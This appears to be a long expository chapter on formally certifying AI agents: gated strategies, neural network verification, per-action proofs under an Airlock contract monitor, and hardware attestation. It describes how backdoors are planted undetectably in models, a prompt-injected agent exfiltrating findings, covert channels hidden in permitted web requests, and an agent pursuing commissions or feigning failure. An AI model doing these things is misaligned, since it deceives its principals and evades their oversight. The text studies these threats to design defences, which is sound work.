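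An opponent without a gate can exploit Alice's agent in the final round. If the opponent cooperates nine times and then defects, it gets 32 points and Alice gets 27, and there is no eleventh round in which her agent could respond. Alice could switch the gate on only for opponents that have a certificate for the same property. The property would then refer to itself, as F does, and she could use the same construction.

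Even between two gated agents, the certificate allows Alice's strategy to defect forever after a single defection by the opponent. This matters if moves are sometimes garbled in transit. With a 1% chance of error per move, there is about an 87% chance of at least one error in 100 rounds. A more forgiving gate would count defections and allow one only while Alice's agent has defected fewer times than its opponent. The proof has the same form, with "Alice's count is at most Bob's count" as the invariant. Two strategies could still keep answering each other's single defections, but neither could punish one error permanently.

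A strategy could also trick its opponent into defecting first, for example by sending it a false warning. And it might do harm through channels the game doesn't model. An agent with access to email could cooperate in every round while sending Bob's customer list to his competitors. The proof would still be correct, but the certified statement would cover less than Bob might assume.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, built a system for running AI agents with gates of this kind and proved some of its properties in Lean. An agent can start other agents and lend them part of its budget, and they proved that the whole group can't spend more than the first agent's budget. This proof covers a single batch of loans, and later loans need a further proof. They also proved that an agent's file tools can't name a path outside the agent's own folders. That proof concerns only the text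 of the path, so the system checks for links to other folders while it runs. The system's limits stay the same even if a malicious email changes what the language model asks for.

### Proving properties of neural networks

A gate lets the producer certify limits on a network's actions. To certify the network's choices within those limits, the producer has to prove something about the network itself, usually that no input in a given range produces an output in a given set.

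For example, suppose a tiny network sets a surcharge y based on a change x in the market price, where x is between −1 and 1. It computes y by adding two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The contract caps the surcharge at 1.

A verifier might first bound each unit separately. Each is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier can then split the range of x at 0. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is 0 and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property.

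Every additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could require 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good verifiers rule out most cases without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, which means they may fail to prove a true property, though they never accept a false one.

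Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on problems such as these:

| Task | Parameters | What the property covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision** | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements, such as an aircraft's position | 116 seconds |
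| **Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot** | 4,000 | A region around a sentence and its paraphrases | 20 seconds |
| **Classifying images with a small transformer** | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel of one image | 100 seconds |
| **Classifying images with a large, older network** | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values of an image | 20 minutes on average |

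The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. This figure is a poor guide to networks in general, because the people who propose the problems pick networks and properties that tools have some chance of handling in the time allowed. Most of the image problems also concern one picture at a time, so a proof that small changes to one photograph don't affect the answer gives a consumer no assurance about any other photograph.

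Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it has drawbacks. One such network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but a verifier could certify its robustness to small changes on only 66%. Across six networks of this type, 5% of 60,000 properties remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

The field is growing quickly. The competition ranked seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen in 2026. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A new specification language can express properties that compare several runs of a network, so a seller could state that its pricing network never quotes a higher price per unit for a larger order.

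### Certificates from network verifiers

A consumer can't simply trust a verifier's answer. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 answers from one leading tool and 955 from another as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The second tool's developer blames a last-minute bug. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers should output certificates that a small checker can check, since the verifiers themselves are too complex to prove correct.

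If a property is false, a counterexample is a short certificate of that, which anyone can test by running the network. Certifying cooperation requires a proof that no counterexample exists. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a format for such proofs that uses a tree with one branch for each case the verifier considered. The checker goes through the tree and does simple arithmetic at each branch. But the tree can be enormous, and according to the paper, a way to produce short proofs for every true property would show that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

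*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that better bookkeeping reduces the size of the proofs by 37% to 82% on average, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal. For now, a producer could attach such a proof to a small pricing network but not to a language model.

### Language models

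A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, so there are roughly 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one, since the only violation could be in the last. It proposes restricting the claim to inputs that follow a formal pattern, so that a verifier can check whole families of texts at once. A trading agent could do this by accepting only offers in a fixed format, such as a product code, a quantity and a price.

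Other researchers study small changes around a single text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let these numbers vary slightly. They applied their method to two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. On the larger version, it certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per case. A search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable.

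These results are of limited use to a counterpart. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, changes of the size they study go only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing even one word. The results for whole models also depend on an error estimate from sampling, with an added safety margin, which makes them good evidence but not a proof that a consumer could check.

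Another approach starts by working out how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small transformers that output the largest number in a list, with the aim of proving that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values, the obvious proof runs the network on all 17 million lists. If a researcher discovers that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, a proof can instead check how attention differs between each of the 4,096 pairs of values and derive a bound from that.

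In the study, a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network and an explanation of how it works, then calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance.

The main obstacle is "compounding structureless errors", a term from the 2024 study. No explanation fits a network exactly, and the small deviations follow no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 10. The gap widens with more layers, and eventually the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

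Even a tight bound on average performance may be too weak for an agent that faces opponents. If Alice's agent provably honours 99% of possible requests, Bob still doesn't know whether his will be among them. An agent designed to cheat could put all its violations in the remaining 1%.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest producer can hide such violations from any efficient test. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

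The first construction works for any classifier. The company adds a component that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But someone who can read the classifier's code might notice the component.

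The second construction is hidden even from someone who has the network's weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of model, including a network with a single hidden layer. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network used in language models.

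A sound checker would not be fooled, because no proof exists that a backdoored network has no backdoor. But undetectable backdoors make it hard for honest producers to find proofs for their own networks. Suppose an efficient program could usually prove that small changes to an honest network's input never alter its answers. It would always fail on backdoored networks, which lack that property, so anyone could use it to tell the two apart. If the backdoor is undetectable, no such program exists. But if a training method produces networks that an efficient tool can certify, nobody can hide a backdoor of this kind within the range that the certificates cover.

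Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defences that don't require finding the backdoor.

- **Proving that training was honest.** The producer can prove that it ran the agreed method with random numbers it didn't choose. This costs much more than the training alone, and it doesn't help if the client is also relying on the producer to choose the method.
- **Training a little more.** The client can continue training the network in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The signature-based backdoors can survive this.
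- **Adding noise to inputs.** Random noise can drown out the small changes that trigger a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how large they are.

In 2024, Goldwasser and three co-authors showed how to remove backdoors without detecting them in some restricted settings, such as when the correct answers follow a linear rule.

An agent could have a backdoor that makes it defect whenever a message contains the right signature. Bob could not discover this through any amount of testing. But if the agent's moves go through Alice's gate, the backdoor can't make it defect first, because the proof about the gate holds for every strategy the agent could use.

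### How far proofs might reach into learned agents

One view is that certificates for learned agents will stay limited to gates. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, write that traditional verification doesn't scale to the most powerful systems, and the results for language models so far support this. Making networks simpler to analyse can also make them less capable. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives the example of limiting how quickly a network's output can change, which prevents a transformer from focusing sharply on one part of its input, as it must to follow exact procedures. However good the tools become, nobody can prove that an agent acts in Bob's interest without a formal statement of that interest.

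The opposing view is that better tools and designs will extend what can be certified. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs. That progress concerns ordinary software, but producers can turn more of an agent into ordinary software. In Eisenach and colleagues' system, an agent that notices itself repeating a procedure can write it as a Lean program and then use that. A producer could prove how such a program behaves, but very little about the network that previously carried out the same steps.

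Small networks could also become part of the gate. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition have only 4,000 parameters, and their designers suggest using verified models to screen what reaches a larger one. But the proof covers only the classifier, not the much larger network that first turns each sentence into numbers, and an unexpected paraphrase may fall outside the verified region.

Hammond and Adam-Day propose replacing the fixed checker with a trained one. A weaker but trusted network learns to question a stronger, untrusted one about a claim, such as whether a piece of code does what a client asked for. This could handle claims that nobody can write as a formula. But the trained checker might have undiscovered weaknesses, which an opponent would have good reason to look for, so it would lack the soundness that protects DUPOC and Reciprocator.

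For any agent that uses a large language model today, the evidence favours gates. It favours proofs about the network itself only where the network is small and takes a few numbers as input. The range of behaviour that can be certified will probably grow mainly because producers put more of an agent's decisions into code. A certificate for a full-sized language model would be stronger evidence that proofs can cover the rest of an agent's decisions, provided it covered every message of a realistic length and a separate checker could verify it.

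## Certifying each action instead of the whole agent

A gate like Alice's applies a fixed rule that must be simple enough to evaluate on the spot, and someone must prove in advance that every action the rule allows complies with the agreement. The gate could instead require the agent to prove, before each action, that the action complies. Then nobody has to prove anything about the agent or work out in advance which actions to allow.

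Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out this design in detail. Two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent that does the work runs inside a program called the Airlock, which also holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a passport. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to carry out an operation, known as a tool call, and each request must include a proof. The Airlock makes the call if the proof is valid and otherwise returns an error, after which the agent can correct the proof or try something else. Anyone can host an Airlock, because both parties can use the hardware to confirm which software is running before they sign.

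### The parts of the contract

In the travel contract from the previous section, the family hires the agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | The facts that the contract keeps track of | Money committed, hotel ratings and bookings, who has received the passport, the visa, the time |
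| **Constraints** | What must hold at every moment | At most 2,000 euros committed, passport only to the consulate, every booked hotel rated at least 7 out of 10 |
| **Tools** | The calls that the agent may request | Rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport, settle |
| **Tool models** | For each call, the states it could lead to | A booking may succeed or fail |
| **View** | The part of the state that the agent can see | All records and messages, but not the passport's contents |
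| **Control step** | What the Airlock does without being asked | Waits, or ends the contract if the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days are running out |
| **Goal** | What the agent must prove to get paid | Confirmed rooms for all three nights and a granted visa |

The family also places 300 euros in escrow with the Airlock, separate from the travel budget. This is the agency's fee.

The tool models need the most care. A model must include every state that occurs. For a booking, these include the states in which the agent is waiting for the hotel's answer, as well as the final states. The model must also include changes that the call doesn't cause, such as new mail arriving. It may contain states that never occur, though these can make it impossible to prove that a safe call is safe.

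### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement to be proved itself, just as the consumer in proof-carrying code derives the formula from the code it received. Ciliberto and colleagues call this statement the obligation:

```
For every state that satisfies the constraints and matches the agent's view:
    1. the tool model contains at least one state that the call could lead to, and
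    2. every state that the call could lead to, according to the model,
       satisfies the constraints
```

Suppose the agent asks to book Hotel Aurora for the first night for up to 900 euros. It has committed no money yet, and the hotel has a rating of 8. According to the model, the agent will have committed either 0 or 900 euros after this action. Both amounts are below 2,000 euros, the rating is at least 7, and a booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. The proof consists of these few checks.

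The words "for every state" matter when the agent can't see everything. Suppose its view showed the committed total only to the nearest hundred euros. A displayed total of 1,400 could then be anything from 1,350 to 1,450. A booking for 600 euros would fit the budget if the true total were 1,400, but not if it were 1,450, so the most the agent could prove safe is 550 euros.

Line 1 prevents the Airlock from making calls that the model doesn't cover. If the booking model covered only nights 1 to 3, it would contain no states for a booking on night 4. Line 2 would then be true of that call, because no state would violate the constraints. Without line 1, the Airlock would make the call even though nobody had described its effects.

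Line 1 also controls payment. The model of the settlement call contains states only if the goal holds, so the agent can prove line 1 only by proving that it has finished the job. The Airlock then pays out the escrow without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the fee.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is the least restrictive safe test, given the same models and view. Any other safe rule allows only calls that pass this test and may block some that do. For example, a rule that caps each night at 600 euros keeps a three-night trip within 2,000 euros. But it would block a trip with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900.

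### Changes while the agent prepares a proof

Writing and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change in the meantime. So the agent states how many control steps may pass between the view of the state it relied on and the call. Its proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. If more steps pass, the request expires.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the running jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes up to five minutes, so the contract must always reserve 10 euros for the shutdown. The bill stands at 70 euros, and the agent wants to start another job that costs 1 euro a minute. This would raise the reserve to 15 euros, so the bill can be at most 85 euros when the job starts.

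If each control step takes one minute, the agent can allow for seven of them. The bill would reach at most 84 euros, and adding the reserve gives 99. With eight steps, the bill could reach 86 euros, for a total of 101, so no proof exists. The agent has seven minutes to find its proof and get it through the checker. (This assumes that starting a job takes no time.)

The control step also protects the budget if the agent stops responding. Before waiting another minute, it checks that enough money will remain for a shutdown. With the original jobs, another minute of waiting plus a five-minute shutdown could cost up to 12 euros, so the Airlock stops the jobs itself once the bill exceeds 88 euros.

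### A trip from booking to payment

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the travel contract with an agent that doesn't always act in the family's interest. The requests below follow their example, with prices for nights 2 and 3 filled in.

| The agent's request | What the Airlock does |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros | Rejects the request, because the hotel has no rating |
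| Rate Hotel Belvedere | Records a rating of 5 |
| Rate it again | Returns the same 5 |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | Records a rating of 8 |
| Book Aurora for night 1 for 900 euros | Makes the booking and records 900 euros as committed |
| Book nights 2 and 3 for 500 euros each | Makes the bookings, for a total of 1,900 euros |
| Send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email | Rejects the request, because the address isn't the consulate's |
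| Settle | Rejects the request, because the visa is still pending |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Sends it, and the consulate later grants the visa |
| Settle | Pays the agency 300 euros |

To book Belvedere, the agent would have to prove that the hotel has a rating of at least 7, which is false. The Airlock can therefore block the booking without having to detect the commission or the fraudulent email. If the agent had not proved the goal within 30 days, the Airlock would have ended the contract and refunded the escrow.

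In Ciliberto and colleagues' payment design, the Airlock records the full amount of a payment before it sends the payment instruction. If the agent requests 900 euros and then 1,200, the record already shows 900 when the second request arrives. No proof exists for the second payment, because it would bring the total to 2,100 euros, which is over the budget. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, the agent could make both requests in quick succession, and each would appear to fit the budget because the record would still show 0. The Airlock never removes an entry, so the record also covers charges that arrive after the contract has ended.

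### What the guarantee depends on

The main theorem is that the constraints hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument goes one operation at a time, like the proof about Alice's gate. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints. The parties establish once, before the contract starts, that each control step preserves them. Each tool call preserves them because the Airlock has checked a proof that it does. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their results in Lean.

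For the theorem to protect the family's actual money and passport, seven assumptions must hold:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The tool models contain every state that can actually occur.
3. The Airlock starts the contract in a state that satisfies the constraints, and its own control steps preserve them.
4. The Airlock runs its procedure as specified.
5. The records describe the world correctly.
6. The constraints are enough to give the parties the protection they want.
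7. The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's intentions or reasoning, so the agency could replace its language model halfway through the trip without anyone having to redo a proof about the tools.

Whether the fifth assumption holds depends on companies that the parties don't control. If a hotel charges 150 euros more than agreed and the payment provider lets the charge through, the Airlock's records still show 1,900 euros, but the family has paid 2,050. The hotel could also cancel a confirmed booking, and the agent might still collect its fee. To prevent this, the hotel would have to commit to holding the room, and the contract would have to check at settlement that this commitment is still valid.

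The sixth fails if the parties leave something out. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. They suggest that an AI system could look for such gaps before the parties sign by showing them trips that satisfy every clause but are useless.

The seventh requires a sandbox, an isolated environment with no other route to the outside. This can be hard to achieve. If the agent runs on a model provider's servers, the provider receives everything the agent sees, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. In the travel contract, the Airlock keeps the passport's contents out of the agent's view, so they can't leak this way.

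Even if all seven assumptions hold, the family may not get its trip. The theorem covers safety properties, and the only progress it guarantees is that a contract with a deadline starts to close by that deadline. The agent might book two nights for 1,400 euros and then stop. The escrow would go back to the family after 30 days, but the termination rule doesn't cancel the bookings, so the family might have to pay for rooms it can't use.

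Ciliberto and colleagues also report no measurements of how long agents take to find the proofs, how many requests expire, or how often agents complete their tasks. They say that a future evaluation should count completed work as well as violations, since an Airlock that rejected everything would allow no violations. Without these results, it is hard to judge whether the design is practical for anything more complicated than the travel contract.

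Their paper also covers only one agent under one contract. They announce a second paper on agents that share resources and on subcontracts. Sharing adds a complication, because two agents could each prove from the same view that a payment of 1,200 euros fits a shared budget of 2,000. After the first payment, the second proof would be out of date. For a single agent, the Airlock avoids this by rejecting any request based on a view from before the latest tool call. Eisenach and colleagues have proved a simpler result about groups, that an agent can't give an agent it starts more authority than it has itself.

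### When the gate can decide for itself

Every proof in the travel contract requires only comparing numbers and looking up names, which the Airlock could do itself without a proof from the agent. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Its agents look for security weaknesses in a client's website, so they need to be able to attack that site, but they must not attack anyone else's.

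In the main example, the agent may contact only subdomains of example.com. It may only use two types of web request, GET and HEAD, which read from a site, and may send at most 10,000 of them. It may not touch local files, and it may report its findings only to the dashboard of the operator who authorised the test. Before each action, a monitor checks five things:

1. The target is within the agreed scope.
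2. The contract allows this type of action.
3. No clause specifically forbids it.
4. Enough of the budget is left.
5. Any findings the action discloses go to an approved recipient.

Suppose the agent requests an administration page on example.com, and the server redirects it to example-corp.com. The monitor allows the first request and blocks the second, because the new address is outside the scope. If hidden instructions on a page lead the agent to try to send all its findings to an attacker's site, the monitor blocks that request for the same reason. It also blocks any request beyond the limit of 10,000, even a harmless one.

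David and colleagues proved that the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract, whatever the agent tries to do. They checked the core of the proof in Lean. As with the Airlock, this holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor. The monitor must also be able to read what it checks. For example, it has to check web requests before they are encrypted, because afterwards it can't distinguish a GET request from one that submits data.

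The guarantee doesn't cover hidden messages inside permitted actions. For example, an agent could spell out its findings in the addresses of the pages it requests from example.com, and an attacker who has taken control of that site could read them.

A monitor that decides whether to allow each action without needing a proof has a practical advantage, because the agent never has to give up a permitted action that it can't prove is permitted. If the monitor knows the committed total, it can enforce a budget with the rule "committed total plus new amount is at most 2,000", which is no stricter than the Airlock's obligation. In a case as simple as the travel contract, requiring the agent to supply proofs therefore adds work without making the family any safer.

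Supplied proofs are more useful when no monitor could always decide whether an action complies with a contract. Suppose a contract pays a developer to deliver a program that never deletes customer records. By Rice's theorem, no monitor can decide this correctly for every program. But the developer can write the program so that this property can be proved, then supply the proof, and the Airlock only has to check the proof.

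### Turning a rule into polynomials

Supplied proofs can also help when the data behind an action is very large or confidential. Murdoch Gabbay proposes succinct proofs for this purpose in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*. His method translates a rule into polynomials so that the result is 0 if the rule holds and positive if it doesn't.

| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
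| **a = b** | (a − b)² |
| **A and B** | A + B |
| **A or B** | A × B |
| **A holds for every column of a table** | The sum of A over all columns |
| **A comparison such as a < b** | 0 if it holds for every column, otherwise 1 |

Squaring the errors prevents them from cancelling out, so their sum is 0 only if every error is 0. This makes the sum of squares work as "and". A product works as "or" because it is 0 if at least one factor is 0.

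For example, suppose the travel agency has to show that its bookings stayed within 2,000 euros. It keeps the following table:

| Booking | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total before** | 0 | 900 | 1,400 |
| **Price** | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| **Total after** | 900 | 1,400 | 1,900 |

The rule has three parts. Each total after a booking is the total before it plus the price. Each booking either is the first and starts from 0, or starts from the total that the previous one ended with. No total exceeds 2,000. For column x, this becomes:

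```
P1(x) = (after(x) − before(x) − price(x))²
P2(x) = [(x − 1)² + before(x)²] × (before(x) − after(x − 1))²
P3    = 0 if every total after a booking is at most 2,000, otherwise 1

The rule holds if P1 and P2, added up over x = 1, 2 and 3, plus P3, give 0.
```

Here before(x), price(x) and after(x) are polynomials that pass through the values in the table, like T in the squaring example. For the table above, every term is 0. In the first column, the bracket in P2 is 0 because x is 1 and the total before is 0. In the other columns, the second factor is 0 because the totals match.

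Now suppose the agency tries to hide 100 euros by starting the second booking from 800 instead of 900, which makes the final total 1,800. Each addition is still correct, so P1 is 0 everywhere. But P2(2) is (1 + 800²) × (800 − 900)², or 6,400,010,000, so the rule fails.

The agency can then make a succinct proof that it has a table for which the result is 0. The family can check the proof quickly even if the table is enormous. The agency can also keep the price of each hotel secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. But the proof doesn't show that the table lists every booking the agency made. That requires other evidence, such as signed records from the payment provider.

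Gabbay's main example is a table of powers, such as 2² = 4, in which each column also points to the column it was calculated from. A table with only the entry 2² = 4 fails the test, even though the entry is correct, because the column for 2¹ = 2 is missing. The agent's action therefore has to come with evidence that it follows the rule.

In this translation, "for every" covers only the columns of a table, but the Airlock's obligation covers every state a call could lead to, and there may be infinitely many. To certify such a statement with Gabbay's method, the agent would first have to find an ordinary proof and then put its steps into the table.

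In other systems, "proof" means something weaker. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses the word for structured records that accompany an action, such as approval receipts, assumptions and material for replaying the action. A receipt may show that a manager approved a 2,500-euro booking, which helps establish who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the booking is within a 2,000-euro budget.

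### Choosing between the two designs

| | A proof for each action | A proof about the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | One call and everything it could lead to | The agent's behaviour in every case that the certified statement covers |
| **Which agents can use it** | Any agent that the Airlock can isolate | Agents whose relevant code someone can analyse |
| **What it needs at run time** | An intermediary that controls what is at stake | A way to tell that the certified agent is the one running |
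| **When the agent changes** | The guarantee still holds | The producer needs a new certificate |
| **What others learn in advance** | What the agent can't do | What the agent will do, if the statement covers it |

For an agent built on a large language model, a proof for each action is much easier to obtain than a proof about the model. The agent has to find a new proof for every call instead of one proof for all of them, but each proof concerns only the tools and the contract.

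The drawback is that the agent can still choose anything within the limits. If Hotel Belvedere had a rating of 7, the agency's agent could book it for the commission, even if a better hotel cost less. The agent could also do nothing and claim it had failed to find a proof. The log that both parties can read lists only accepted requests, so the family couldn't tell whether the agent had tried.

DUPOC and Reciprocator must decide whether to cooperate before they see what the other side does. They can use a certificate for F(B) to tell whether Bob's agent will cooperate with them, because it covers how his agent treats any program with a valid certificate. They couldn't learn this from a proof that his agent acted properly yesterday or that its next payment fits a budget.

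An intermediary can sometimes make such a prediction unnecessary. This example extends the idea to two agents, a case that Ciliberto and colleagues' paper doesn't cover. Suppose cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma means handing something over, such as money or goods. Alice and Bob can each place their contribution with an Airlock, which exchanges the two if both arrive and returns the contribution if only one does. If Alice deposits, she gets 3 if Bob does too and 1 if he doesn't. If she doesn't deposit, she gets 1 either way, so she loses nothing by depositing, whatever she believes about Bob's agent.

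This works only if both sides trust the same Airlock and the Airlock can hold what they are exchanging, such as a payment or a file. It can't take back a secret that Bob already knows or make his agent put effort into a negotiation. Agents that meet without a shared intermediary, or whose cooperation can't be held in escrow, still need a reason to expect each other to cooperate.

The designs differ less if we treat the Airlock and the agent inside it as one program. Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem holds for every agent, so it is a proof about this combined program. Bob can use it to show in advance that his agent will never exceed its budget. He can't use it to show that his agent will cooperate, because checking proofs only blocks calls and doesn't make the agent request any. To give the combined program property F, he would need to make the Airlock's control step cooperate whenever it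 receives a valid certificate, without waiting for the agent.

A contract can also require both kinds of proof. Suppose the family lets the travel agent subcontract work, but only to agents with property F. No monitor can decide whether an arbitrary program has this property, so the travel agent can include the subcontractor's certificate in the proof for the hiring call, and the Airlock can check both together.

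## Tying the certificate to the agent that actually runs

A subcontractor's certificate proves how a particular program behaves, but not that the subcontractor will run that program. Proof-carrying code doesn't have this problem, because the kernel runs the same bytes it has just checked. When two companies' agents deal with each other, each company usually runs its agent on its own machines, and the other company sees only the agent's messages.

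Suppose Bob sends Alice the code of Reciprocator with a valid certificate, then runs a program that always defects. Alice's Reciprocator checks the certificate and cooperates. Bob gets 5 instead of the 3 he would have earned by running the program he sent, and Alice gets 0. The check was correct, since Reciprocator does have property F.

If Alice expects this substitution, she will ignore certificates and defect, and both will get 1. This hurts an honest Bob too. He would gain from any way of showing which program he runs, as long as it reduces his payoff by less than 2 points per encounter. Signing the code doesn't help, because a signature doesn't show that he runs it.

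| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral host** | The submitted programs run, and their moves take effect | Both sides hand over their code and data | The host |
| **Attestation** | A message came from the certified program | Special hardware and a small loss of speed | The hardware and its manufacturer |
| **Succinct proof of each output** | The committed program produced this output from this input | Far more computing than the run itself | The checker and its cryptography |
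| **Deposit** | A proven substitution costs Bob money | Money tied up during the deal | Whoever holds the deposit and judges disputes |

### A neutral host

Program games assume that someone runs the submitted programs and carries out their moves. Alice and Bob can appoint a host, such as an exchange, to do this. The host collects both programs and both certificates before it runs anything, so Bob can't swap his program or fake a failed connection.

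The host needs the money in advance, as does an Airlock that holds both sides' contributions. If the host only announces that Bob's program cooperates and leaves Bob to pay, he can refuse.

However, Bob has to give the host his agent, including its pricing strategy and perhaps a language model that cost millions to train. The host could leak these to Alice, or take a bribe from her to run something else. Alice and Bob can use attestation to check what the host runs, as the parties do in Ciliberto and colleagues' design. Bob can also use attestation on his own machines, without a host.

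### Attestation by trusted hardware

An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software is running on it. The software runs in an enclave, an isolated environment that the machine's owner can't read or alter. If Bob runs his agent in one, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates a digest of it, called the measurement.
2. The program creates a private key that never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key.
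3. Alice sends a new random number.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the public key and Alice's number, using a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
5. Alice checks the signature and compares the measurement with the digest of the program that the certificate is about.
6. From then on, she accepts only messages signed with the enclave's private key.

The random number stops Bob from reusing an attestation from last week, when he may have run a different program. The private key stops him from showing Alice a genuine attestation for Reciprocator and then using another program on the same machine to answer her.

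The digests must match exactly. If the certificate is about source code and the processor measures machine code, Alice needs a compiler that always turns the same source into the same machine code, so she can reproduce the measurement. The measurement can also cover much more than the agent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares two Intel designs. SGX protects a single application with a minimal operating-system library. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to use but adds an entire operating system to the trusted base.

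Attestation slows a model only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues ran the 2023 language model Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On a single processor, SGX reduced performance by about 5% to 6% and TDX by about 6% to 11%. Using two processors, which the largest version required, raised TDX's overhead to 12% to 24%. On an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, the smallest version lost 4% to 8% of its throughput, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the newer H200 with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its attestation layer added no further slowdown.

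Models too large for one graphics processor are harder to protect. Chrapek and colleagues report that connecting confidential H100 machines limited data transfer to 3 gigabytes per second, down from 40 without protection. They expected the next generation of hardware to help but still add some overhead.

Bob can often avoid this by leaving the model outside the enclave. His proof of F(B) doesn't depend on the model, so the enclave only needs to contain the certificate check and the code that sends the move. The model can run on ordinary hardware and pass its suggestions to the enclave.

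But Bob still controls the power supply and the network. If his program outputs "cooperate", he can discard the message before it reaches anyone. F(B) covers only what the program outputs, so Alice could still cooperate and get nothing in return. The two enclaves can avoid this by sending their moves to a neutral party that carries them out only when both have arrived. This party doesn't need to see either program.

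### Proving each output

Bob can also do without special hardware. He publishes a digest of his program as a commitment, then attaches to each move a succinct proof that the program with this digest produced that move from the stated input. A marketplace that both companies use can reject any move without a valid proof. If Bob has committed to Reciprocator and Alice has supplied her certificate, he can't feasibly produce a valid proof for "defect", so he can only cooperate or make no move.

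This is practical for a program like Reciprocator, which spends most of its run checking one certificate. That check takes about 0.3 milliseconds if the certificate is as short as the 852-byte example. If making a proof takes 100,000 times as long as the run, as assumed earlier, Bob needs about 30 seconds to make one.

Language models perform far more computation, but proofs about them have become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that runs on a single graphics processor. According to Solberg, the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026),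 Anthropic reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

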